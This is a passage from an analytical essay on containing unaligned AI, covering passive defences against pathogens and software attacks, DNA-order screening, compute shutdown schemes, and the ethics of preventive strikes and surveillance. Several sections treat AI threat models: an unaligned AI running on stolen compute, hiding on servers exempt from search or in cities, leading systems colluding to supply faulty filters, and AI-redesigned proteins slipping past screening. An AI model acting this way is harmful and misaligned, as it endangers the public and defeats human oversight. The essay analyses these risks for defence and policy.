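The alternative to watching minor holders of unaligned AIs, or striking them first, is to make everyone else hard to destroy. An enforcer has to foresee an attack only if it would do unbearable harm. If people in a city breathe filtered air and can get a vaccine within weeks, releasing a virus there is a serious crime but not the end of civilisation, and ordinary police can look for the culprit afterwards.

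### How much defence relaxes the demands on monitoring

With ten attempts a year, an enforcer that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe over a century below 1% can miss only about one attempt in 100,000. That figure assumes that every missed attempt succeeds. If a missed attempt causes a catastrophe only with probability *q*, the expected number of catastrophes is *amqT*, and the limit of one in 100,000 applies to *mq* instead of *m* alone.

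The table shows the effect, and its last column uses the earlier example of a detector that catches 99% of plotters and flags one innocent person in a thousand.

| Chance that a missed attempt causes a catastrophe | Attempts the enforcer can miss | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
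| 1 in 100,000 | All of them | None |

If defences made 999 out of every 1,000 attacks survivable, the number of innocent people under suspicion worldwide would fall from about a billion to about eight million.

Reducing the harm from each attack has a similar effect. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and people would accept 10,000 expected deaths a year from them, which is less than a hundredth of the number who die on the world's roads. If a successful attack kills a billion people, the enforcer can miss one attempt in a million. If it kills 100,000, the enforcer can miss one in a hundred, and if it kills 1,000, the enforcer doesn't need to stop any.

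Defence also weakens the case for striking first. In the earlier example, leaving a minor holder alone cost the majority an expected 15% of its wealth, through destruction or concessions to threats, while a strike cost 1% even if it worked. If defences cut the risk and the concessions twentyfold, leaving the minor holder alone would cost only 0.75%, so even a strike that was certain to succeed would no longer be worth it.

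### Pathogens

Attackers have their largest advantage in biology, and an unaligned AI could not catch a disease it spread. But most of the feared pathogens spread through indoor air, which people can clean without knowing which pathogens are in it. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills microbes and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal light. In a room-sized chamber, the lamps cut live airborne bacteria by 98%.

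An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose cleaner air blocks 70% of transmission. Each carrier of the original strain of Covid-19, which spread to about three people per carrier, would then infect 0.9 people on average, and the epidemic would die out. A virus that normally spreads to eight people per carrier would still spread to 2.4. If masks and staying at home cut the remaining transmission by 60%, that figure would fall to 0.96. A virus as contagious as measles, which spreads to about 15 people per carrier, would still spread to 1.8 with both measures in place, so the epidemic would keep growing.

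Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, imagines a defence of this kind in *d/acc* (2025). In his story, a dangerous virus appears in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people update their pocket air testers to recognise the virus. About 60% of them wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected. The outbreak disappears in two months. The arithmetic above suggests that such an outcome is possible for a moderately contagious virus, though the story itself is not evidence.

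Slower spread also gives other defences time to work. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval in Britain, and an international effort now aims to do the same in 100 days. If cases double every five days, they grow about a million-fold in that time, but only 16-fold if cleaner air stretches the doubling time to 25 days. Early detection gives defenders more time. In 2022, routine tests of London's sewage found poliovirus before doctors had reported any cases. Meanwhile, reusable respirators could protect the workers who supply food and electricity. At $40 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $2 billion.

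People might not be able to install all these defences in time. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) discusses the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He replies that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This requires the second-strongest AI to be on people's side, but in *AI 2027* the leading systems collude, and they could supply filters that don't work. His reply is more convincing where unaligned AI holds only 1% of resources and most capable systems do what people want.

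### Software

Software is easier to defend than bodies in one way, because a programmer who fixes a flaw can send the fix to everyone. AI has made flaws much easier to find, for attackers as well as defenders. The largest public test of whether defenders can keep up is Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began giving selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for weaknesses.

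Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the other listed findings, 193 had not yet been reported to the software's maintainers, 4,866 had been reported but not fixed, and 217 had been fixed.

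These counts come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. VulnCheck points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the two months when Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly 50 years to clear the existing reports.

The true rate of repair is higher. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, about one in eight. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), this larger count of patches includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report, but neither count includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make quietly to their own products.

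Organisations with paid engineers have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and customers of a commercial Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. But much of the internet depends on free software that a few volunteers maintain, and some of them have asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability, though someone still had to read them. Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is the human capacity to check reports and to write and deploy fixes.

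VulnCheck found that attackers had so far exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about present-day criminals, who often have easier ways in, but less so about an unaligned AI that can search for flaws itself and needs only one that works. Even a released fix protects only those who install it, since GLM 5.3 built attacks from the fixes Firefox had published.

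The evidence from Glasswing therefore gives reason to hope that AI can help defenders get ahead if it also writes, tests and installs the repairs, as seems to be happening at large companies. If it only produces reports for tired volunteers, it adds to the list of flaws they have yet to fix.

### Power, data centres and shelters

Protecting physical infrastructure is slower because every site needs its own concrete and spare parts. Ukraine has built concrete shells around some of its electrical transformers, and these can stop drones but not a direct hit from a large missile. Making sites replaceable often costs less than making them indestructible. For example, some Amazon customers had already moved their work out of Bahrain when the service failed there.

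In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin gave the satellite internet network Starlink as another example of physical resilience. It connected Ukrainians after Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a different satellite network at the start of the 2022 invasion. But a network that is very hard for an enemy to destroy can still depend on one person's decision. Elon Musk, who controls the company that runs Starlink, later said he had refused a request to switch on the service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

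Shelters are the last resort. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, but it designed them for nuclear war, not for a plague that lasts years. A sealed refuge with food and clean air for 10,000 people might prevent human extinction. It would not protect the billions outside, so the death toll would still far exceed the 15% in Bostrom's definition of devastation. It also would not preserve the survivors' share of the world. An attacking AI that could run factories without human help could take over what the dead had owned, then search for the refuge.

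### The case for building defences first

Bostrom himself advocates differential technological development, which means slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, the order matters, because a vaccine that comes before the virus is worth much more than one that comes after. For example, he recommends better disease monitoring and advises against work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium.

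Buterin's "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration) adds to this principle the political condition that protective technologies should not give more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects general conflict, followed by rule by whoever is strongest.

He rejects Bostrom's freedom tags because the authority in charge can itself be the source of danger. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid-19 was airborne, which is a fair example of a central body getting an important question wrong. He also says that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, but scientists have not settled where the virus came from.

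Another passage by Buterin, which a commenter quotes in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, says that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt wolves less. He warns that a powerful AI could take over a top-down system of protection and use it to attack. This objection applies to policing unaligned AI, because a worldwide network of cameras, drones and remote switches would be far more useful to an AI with a small foothold than anything it could build itself. Air filters, by contrast, contain nothing it could take over and use to control people.

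Frelinger and Mueller apply similar reasoning to rival states. Their AGI Rideout strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The best-known of these was the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering its adversaries' AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

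Rideout addresses the fear that makes a state attack its rival early. It offers less protection against a minor holder with a pathogen, because a country cannot ride out an attack that kills most of its people, even if its data centres survive.

Someone also has to pay for defences. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), another RAND paper, gives countries a selfish reason to do so. Suppose one country gains ten units a year from advanced AI and loses four to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later and gains the same amount each year, but loses only one unit. Its total net gains overtake the first country's six years after the first started. But the accidents Jackson considers cost between millions and billions of dollars, well short of a catastrophe. Competition may therefore produce good protection against frequent, moderate losses but very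 little against a rare attack that kills a billion people.

### One open route is enough

An attacker needs to defeat only the defences around one target, if hitting that target is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose hardening cuts the chance of catastrophe to one in 100,000 for attacks that target software, target electricity grids or use known viruses, but a fourth kind of attack still works half the time. The attacker will choose the fourth kind, so the enforcer can miss only one attempt in 50,000, which is barely better than with no defences.

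Mirror bacteria might be a threat that defence and hardening could not stop. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody can make them yet, but if someone did, filtering the air in offices would not protect crops from bacteria that spread through soil.

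Defenders also have to obey the law, while an unaligned AI can run on stolen computers, pay helpers with stolen money and move through any network it can enter. A security company's AI generally can't legally enter a stranger's infected machine to clean it. Police can act only in their own country and usually need evidence of a crime, and an army that crosses a border to disable a server may start a war. Governments can loosen some of these limits. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private American servers without first telling the owners. But each such power makes defence more like the policing that hardening was supposed to make unnecessary.

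The legal handicap matters least for hardening, because owners are free to repair their own software and filter their own air. Lawful defenders also have most of the world's money and can ask for help openly. But millions of owners have to act, and many won't until something goes wrong. A commenter in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* doubts that governments would build such defences in advance, since even Covid-19 did not lead to large investments of this kind. American policy in 2025 supports this doubt. That August, the health department announced it was winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can redesign fastest.

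Buterin thinks the strongest objection to his proposal is that there may not be enough time. If superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies may not be enough, and someone has to slow down the bad ones. He would start with legal liability. It would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

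In one version, every industrial AI chip would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could not use it to favour a friend or punish an enemy. The scheme would not affect consumer computers and would be much less intrusive than a freedom tag, but it would still give three organisations a worldwide off switch. Against a small unaligned AI, it would also have the same drawbacks as any general shutdown of chips.

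### Controls on a few materials and services

Some controls, such as Bostrom's proposal to supply DNA only through a few monitored companies, fall between passive defence and general surveillance. At present suppliers check orders voluntarily, and dangerous orders can get through. Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had shipped them. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

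A screen that misses 3% of orders is useful as one layer among several. If it were combined with defences that make 99 attacks in 100 survivable, the remaining monitoring could miss about one attempt in 30, provided the layers fail independently. But someone who could keep submitting new versions without consequences would have an even chance of getting one through within 23 tries. Suppliers therefore have to report suspicious orders and share what they learn with each other, or the customer can go to another supplier. This is surveillance of a few thousand customers' purchases, which is much narrower than monitoring eight billion people in their homes.

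Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds two measures to Bostrom's list. One is to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can see which lines of research lead to dangerous inventions and steer away from them. The other is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks creates many of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. He also warns that expanding surveillance could itself radicalise people.

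The map would help governments decide which narrow controls to prepare, but it would also show attackers where to look. The second proposal rests mainly on a novel, and even if the proposal is right, it would affect an unaligned AI only through the AI's human helpers. Bostrom had already estimated that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, and that the number could fall anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude. Halving covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

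The same reasoning applies to defences. If the number of people a future weapon could kill is equally uncertain, a defence that halves the deaths will seldom make the difference between a disaster and the end of civilisation. If that uncertainty spans six orders of magnitude, a defence that cuts deaths a thousandfold would make that difference in about half the cases.

### How much policing would remain

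Good defences would leave very different amounts of policing in different domains.

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | What an enforcer would still have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne pathogens | Attackers, by a wide margin | DNA orders, some laboratories, signs of an outbreak |
| Software | Attackers where volunteers do the repairs; closer to even at large companies | Break-ins, mostly after they happen |
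| Power and data centres | Attackers at any single site; defenders where other sites can take over | Sites that nothing else can replace |
| Weapons not yet invented | Unknown | Possibly everyone |

Defence can entirely replace preventive policing if the worst attack by any available route would cause only losses that a society can absorb. The defences must be in place before the weapon is, and they must not depend on machines the attacker could control. Defences for software and electricity supplies could plausibly meet these conditions within a few years if governments pay for the repairs. An unaligned AI might still steal money and computing time, but it could not threaten civilisation by attacking software or electricity supplies.

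Defence against airborne disease is more likely to reduce policing than to end it. Clean air, respirators and fast vaccines might cut the danger a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and controls on DNA could cut it further. Ordinary investigations and checks on a few suppliers might then be reliable enough. But few buildings have this equipment, so an enforcer that relaxed its monitoring now would be relying on protection that is not yet in place.

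Defence fails if a weapon is cheap, its ingredients are everywhere and nothing protects against it. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear explosions, and allows that destruction might keep its advantage however far technology advances. An enforcer facing such a weapon would have only surveillance and force.

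## When are preventive attack and universal surveillance morally permissible?

A preventive strike or a surveillance system can be effective and still be morally wrong. Philosophers have mostly discussed preventive force between states, where the danger comes from people who may later decide to do harm. An unaligned AI is a different case because the people a strike would hurt may not control the AI or know what it is planning.

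### The case against preventive war

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), rejects any attack that is merely preventive, because its victims are soldiers who have not yet threatened anyone. But he allows a state to strike first, even before an attack is imminent, if it faces what he calls a sufficient threat. The adversary must have shown an intent to injure and be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Boasts and insults don't count, nor does an ordinary arms build-up unless it breaks an agreed limit.

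Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In the three weeks before, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the fighting. He still considers the Israeli strike legitimate, partly because Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel could not keep its reservists in uniform for long.

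When destruction is easy, it is easy to show that waiting is risky, so under Walzer's test the argument for a preventive attack depends on intent and preparation. A company that buys 100,000 AI chips has shown no intent to injure anyone. If governments had agreed on a limit, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, a secret breach would look more like a threat, but it still wouldn't prove hostile intent.

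The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He asks whether states should have a general licence to attack anyone who might become dangerous, and gives four reasons why they should not:

- It would permit far too many wars. India and Pakistan could each justify attacking the other, as could the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.
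- Governments would have to rely on forecasts that people make badly. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and high stakes make them less rational.
- It would create new threats. If my rival may attack me because I might attack him, he has become dangerous to me, which gives me grounds to attack him.
- Dishonest governments would use it as a pretext.

Luban puts least weight on dishonesty, because the other three objections hold even if every government is sincere.

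He allows an exception for serious threats from rogue states, such as Hitler's Germany, whose leader had openly praised aggression for years. Only the threatened country may invoke it, and the danger must be physical and arise from the target's deliberate actions. These limits work poorly for AI. A pathogen that could spread everywhere threatens every country, so any government could claim the right to strike. And a state that hosts an unaligned AI by accident has not deliberately threatened anyone, so the exception would not permit attacking it, however great the danger.

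### Who is liable to attack?

Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, starts from individuals rather than states. In his view, people are liable to attack if they have forfeited their right not to be attacked through their own conduct, so a necessary and proportionate attack does not wrong them. Attacking anyone else violates their rights and can be justified only by necessity, meaning that it prevents a much greater harm. Even then, the attacker owes them compensation.

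McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) illustrates the difference with two imaginary cases. In one, a genetic test shows that a five-year-old has a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. Locking him up for life might be permissible, but it would wrong him because he has done nothing. Society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could provide. In the other, your enemy has written in his diary that he plans to kill you next week, when you will be paralysed. The police don't believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, because his planning has made him liable even though no attack is imminent.

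Prevention can therefore be just when it targets the planners. But wars mostly kill soldiers, who may know nothing of their leaders' plans. McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* (2012), argues that even these soldiers can be liable to attack if they chose to join the army, they would obey an order to fight, and their government will order them into an unjust war unless someone stops it. If they aren't liable, the attacker has to justify killing them by necessity. McMahan thinks only near-apocalyptic harms would be large enough, once discounted for uncertainty, to justify a preventive war on that ground. This would rule out nearly every preventive war in history, but not necessarily a strike against an AI that could kill most of humanity.

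Liability in McMahan's sense depends on the facts, and the attacker may be wrong about them. In 2006 he thought there was a very strong case that Israel's raid on Osirak was legitimate prevention. He believed that it had killed nobody and that Israel reasonably feared an Iraqi bomb. The raid killed eleven people, and Iraqi sources have since shown that there was no weapons programme at the time. McMahan wrote this about 25 years after the raid, with far more time to check the facts than an enforcer would have.

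### The legal rule

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before that. Those who consider such strikes lawful usually cite the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American ship supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered that self-defence required a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

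The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* argues that lawyers have misread Webster by treating imminence as the whole test. On its reading, the test is necessity, and timing is one factor in deciding what is necessary. This would strengthen the case of a state that could not expect a later chance to defend itself. But *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, requires a state acting in anticipatory self-defence to be virtually certain that an attack will happen, and of its time, place and author. Investigators who traced an order for pathogen DNA to an unaligned AI might know the attacker and little else.

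Preventive force is illegal unless the UN Security Council authorises it. In a Carnegie Council journal, Kaufman says he thinks preventive war can be morally justified, but that the UN Charter leaves the decision to the Security Council alone. Many philosophers accept such a gap between law and morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those who share McMahan's approach would leave the laws of war largely unchanged for practical reasons.

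These rules apply only across borders. When police seize a server in their own country, domestic law governs the seizure. Lawyers already dispute whether a state may attack an armed group in a country that did not send the group, and an unaligned AI on a server abroad would raise the same dispute.

### When the first attack is final

The best-known argument against waiting comes from the American government's 2002 national security strategy: "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction" (quoted in Steinberg 2016, *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*). National security adviser Condoleezza Rice warned that the smoking gun might be a mushroom cloud. *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) treats her remark as central to the government's reasoning.

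McMahan gives a better version of the argument. All defence is against future harm, since nobody can prevent harm that has already happened. The imminence of an attack therefore matters mainly as evidence that the harm is coming. The law requires individuals to wait partly because the police can protect them in the meantime. If nobody can protect the victims and the first attack would kill them all, a duty to wait amounts to a ban on self-defence.

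This is a good argument against requiring imminence, but it doesn't justify lowering the standard of evidence. The 2002 strategy called for action even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Six months later, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Waiting until an attack is imminent is a crude way to avoid such mistakes, but an enforcer that doesn't wait needs another way to avoid them.

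Even people who judge wars purely by their costs and benefits seldom defend a broad right to wage preventive war. *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Posner and Sykes, 2005) models decisions to attack rogue states and finds that a wider right of self-defence might be appropriate under certain conditions. *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) argues that consequences can justify preventive war in exceptional cases, but that the Iraq war was wrong and the policy behind it too broad.

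### Making attackers answer for mistakes

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose an institution that would partly replace the imminence rule. A state that wants to strike would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the Security Council. After the strike, an impartial body would check whether the state's claims were accurate and its force proportionate. If they were not, the state would face penalties, possibly paid from money deposited in advance. States that had opposed a justified strike would also face penalties. If the Council blocked the strike, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

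Suppose a government would gain $10 billion by wrecking a foreign competitor's data centre, but must first deposit $20 billion that it forfeits if reviewers find no danger. If it privately thinks there is a 5% chance of real danger, it expects to forfeit $19 billion, so it would lose money by striking on a pretext. A government that sincerely wanted to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, and thought it 5% likely, would still strike because it would expect to prevent $50 billion of harm. The deposit therefore deters strikes made for profit but not sincere ones, and at these odds 19 in 20 sincere strikes would hit a harmless target.

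The review would work better after a seizure than after a bombing. Luban doubts that anyone can establish, after a preventive war, whether the threat was real. Investigators who seize a computer can examine the AI on it, but if a missile destroys the computer, they may never learn what the AI would have done. The prospect of a review would therefore give enforcers a reason to prefer seizure, which also kills fewer people than bombing. If the AI made an attack that humanity could not recover from, there might be nobody left to penalize those who had wrongly opposed a strike.

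An AI that can copy itself within days could also spread before the Security Council finishes debating. Governments could instead agree in advance on what evidence would permit a seizure, and review the seizure afterwards. In *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), Steven Lee rejects the moral argument for letting an institution authorize preventive force. A fair procedure can only reduce the chance that the attackers are wrong about the danger, and cannot make an innocent person liable to attack.

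### An AI with no human owner

Suppose an unaligned AI runs on servers that it hijacked or rented with stolen money, and no person directs it. If the AI has no moral status, destroying it wrongs nobody, just like killing a virus. An attacker would need to justify only the harm to people around it.

A hospital whose servers the AI has hijacked is a bystander. In McMahan's example, someone who steals insulin to save a stranger in a diabetic coma acts rightly but still owes the owner compensation. An enforcer that wiped the hospital's servers would likewise owe the hospital compensation, and would have to count any harm to patients against the attack. A helper who knowingly grows a pathogen for the AI is liable, like the enemy with the diary, but a courier who thinks the parcel contains medicine has planned nothing and is at most slightly responsible.

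If the AI does have moral status, the same distinctions apply to it. An AI that is planning a massacre and is responsible for its choices is liable. An AI whose training has only made it likely to become dangerous resembles the five-year-old, so the enforcer should confine it if possible instead of deleting it. Confinement might harm an AI much less than it would harm a child, because the enforcer could stop the program and keep the file until someone found a safe way to run it. But a helper might steal the file and restart it. Raids would also be harder to justify if each copy counted separately, since some copies might have had no part in the plan.

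### An AI whose owner believes it safe

A state that sincerely believes its dangerous AI is safe does not intend to injure anyone. Walzer's test would therefore forbid a war against that state, even if the AI was about to kill millions.

McMahan reaches a different answer. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads towards a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian is permitted to kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because the driver chose an activity with a small, known risk of killing someone. The owner of a powerful AI has also chosen a risky activity. On his account, if the AI really will kill people, an owner who acted in good faith is blameless but still liable. Other philosophers think that a well-founded belief removes liability, and they would count the owner as a bystander.

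The disagreement matters little if an enforcer can stop the AI by seizing machines, since saving many lives can justify taking even a bystander's property, though Robert Nozick argued that people whose risky activities society forbids may be owed compensation. It matters much more if a strike would kill the owner and staff. It is harder to argue that technicians are liable to be killed than that soldiers are, because technicians have not promised to obey an order to kill.

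If the AI is harmless, its owner is not liable to attack, and an attack is unjust even if the enforcer's mistake was reasonable. But an owner who has turned inspectors away may have less ground for complaint. McMahan describes an actor who is hired to scare a fan of horror films and plays a murderer so convincingly that the fan shoots him. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor was liable to be killed, but suggests that people who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may be wronged less when others believe them and attack. This might apply to Saddam Hussein, who left it unclear what weapons he had, but not to the Iraqi civilians who died in the invasion.

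### People who live near the machines

People who live near a data centre are bystanders whether or not its owner is liable to attack, because they neither created the danger nor agreed to bear it. On most accounts, their deaths are easier to justify as a side effect than as an intended part of the strike, but they still count in full when the enforcer judges whether the strike is proportionate. An unscrupulous AI could exploit this by choosing servers in the middle of a city.

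Suppose intelligence agencies find an AI in such a place. They estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will release a pathogen that kills a billion people. The only way to stop it is a missile strike that is certain to work but also certain to kill 50,000 people who live nearby.

On an expected-value view, the enforcer should strike. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, twice as many as the strike would cause. A rights-based view requires much more to justify killing people who are not liable. McMahan gives no number, but suppose a strike must save at least ten expected lives for each bystander it kills. The chance of the attack would then have to be at least 1 in 2,000, so the enforcer must not strike.

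Supporters of expected value must accept that if their rule is always followed, strikes in response to 10,000 such alarms would kill 500 million bystanders to prevent, on average, one attack that would have killed a billion people. Nearly all of the bystanders killed would have been living near an AI that was never going to attack.

Supporters of rights must accept that if enforcers ignored all 10,000 alarms, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one attack, and the expected deaths would be twice what the strikes would cause. They must also defend a cut-off. Under the ten-to-one rule, a strike is permissible if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,999 and forbidden if it is 1 in 2,001, though no intelligence agency could distinguish those probabilities.

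The best reply in defence of expected value is that the policy makes everyone safer in advance. Someone who didn't know where in the world they would live would face about a 12 in a million chance of dying if the enforcer didn't strike, and 6 in a million if it did. But the neighbours do know where they live, and the strike raises their chance of death from 12 in a million to near certainty. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Gabriella Blum and Luban treat using force to reduce one's own risk as a question of when it is moral to transfer risk to others, and here 50,000 people would bear nearly all of the risk.

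The two views can agree if the enforcer can warn the neighbours before striking. Suppose a warning would let all of them leave, but would also give the AI time to escape in one case out of five. The strike would then save 80,000 lives in expectation and kill nobody, a larger net gain than the 50,000 from the surprise attack. This assumes that the warning would not make the AI more likely to attack, which could easily be false.

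### Universal surveillance and the one per cent prisoner

Surveillance is easier to justify than a strike on a city because it need not kill anyone, and the people who bear its burdens also get its protection. The hardest question is how the enforcer may act on suspicion. Bostrom describes, without endorsing, a policy of jailing anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, has a more than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city.

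One objection is that officials would misuse the system. Bostrom grants that it could help despots put down rebellions and intolerant majorities find people with unpopular beliefs. Officials could call a journalist a 2% risk and lock her up. This is a strong practical objection, but it would not apply to a jail run by honest officials with accurate scores, so anyone who thinks such a jail would still be wrong must have another reason.

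The obvious objection to preventive detention is that it punishes people for what they might do. If locking up a child who has a 99% chance of killing someone would wrong him, locking up innocent adults who have a 1% chance would wrong them too. But a 1% chance of killing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, and preventing that many could justify confining one person, just as a deadly epidemic can justify quarantining people who are probably healthy. On this reasoning, detainees would be entitled to decent conditions, regular review and compensation, and nobody could treat them as criminals.

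The enforcer would also have to use the mildest measure that worked. Bostrom mentions two measures milder than prison: cutting off suspects' access to the equipment and materials they would need for an attack, and making people on a list of higher-risk individuals wear the freedom tag, with its cameras and microphones. If either would stop the attack, necessity cannot justify prison.

A score of 1% can also describe two morally different groups of a hundred people. In the first, one person is plotting an attack and the other 99 merely resemble plotters, so those 99 have done nothing to make themselves liable. In the second, all hundred are seriously considering an attack, and each has a 1% chance of going through with it. McMahan thinks even deliberating about murder is blameworthy and can make someone liable, because it raises the risk to the victim. The expected number of attackers is the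 same in both groups, but only in the second has everyone's own conduct given the enforcer a reason to act against them. An attempt to buy smallpox DNA under a false name can provide such a reason, but a person's ancestry or medical history never can.

Some people object to the loss of privacy itself. If a stranger secretly reads your diary, you have lost something even if nothing else happens to you. Bostrom adds that people who know they are on record may become guarded and conventional. This objection applies to everyone who wears a tag, but it can conflict with the objection to jailing innocent people. Bostrom presents such jailing as something governments might try if they lacked universal monitoring. Better monitoring could clear many of the innocent suspects, so people who want to protect both privacy and the innocent may have to give up some of one for the other.

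The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By the same standard, the one per cent prisoner's main grievance is instead that they cannot challenge the score. An independent court, a lawyer and published criteria would help. But published criteria would also show real plotters how to avoid suspicion, and the stronger the case for secrecy, the less outsiders could check the system.

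Pettit's standard also bears on when to build a surveillance network. Bostrom warns that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a reliable network would take many years to build. He suggests that governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused. An unused network would do little damage to privacy and put nobody in jail. But whoever could switch it on would already have power over everyone else, so it would satisfy Pettit only if the people subject to it could stop it from being switched on. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use. This would limit that power as long as the parties stayed independent and could refuse even in an emergency, but refusing then might let an attack through.

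## What happens to power when someone becomes the enforcer?

Reliable containment concentrates power even if everyone involved means well. The enforcer has to be able to search everywhere, because a hidden AI will settle wherever searches are forbidden. If the law exempted newspapers, courts and opposition parties from inspection, the AI would hide on their servers. Without the exemption, the enforcer can read the messages of the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

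The search would also have to cover unwilling countries. Bostrom argues that if one release of a germ could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the systems to prevent it. He compares a country that refused surveillance on constitutional privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates.

The enforcer decides which of the things it sees are threats. Its evidence is often secret and often a forecast, so outsiders can't easily check it. When an official calls a rival's data centre dangerous, the public may have no way to tell whether the official is right, mistaken or lying.

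The enforcer must also be stronger than the largest holder of compute, and stronger than any group likely to resist together. If it could overpower only smaller holders, it would have to leave alone a company that held 20% of the world's compute and refused an inspection. Needing to stay strongest gives the enforcer a reason to hold back anyone who is catching up, even a peaceful neighbour with no unaligned AI. Once everyone else is weaker, nobody can hold the enforcer to its promises, which is the commitment problem again.

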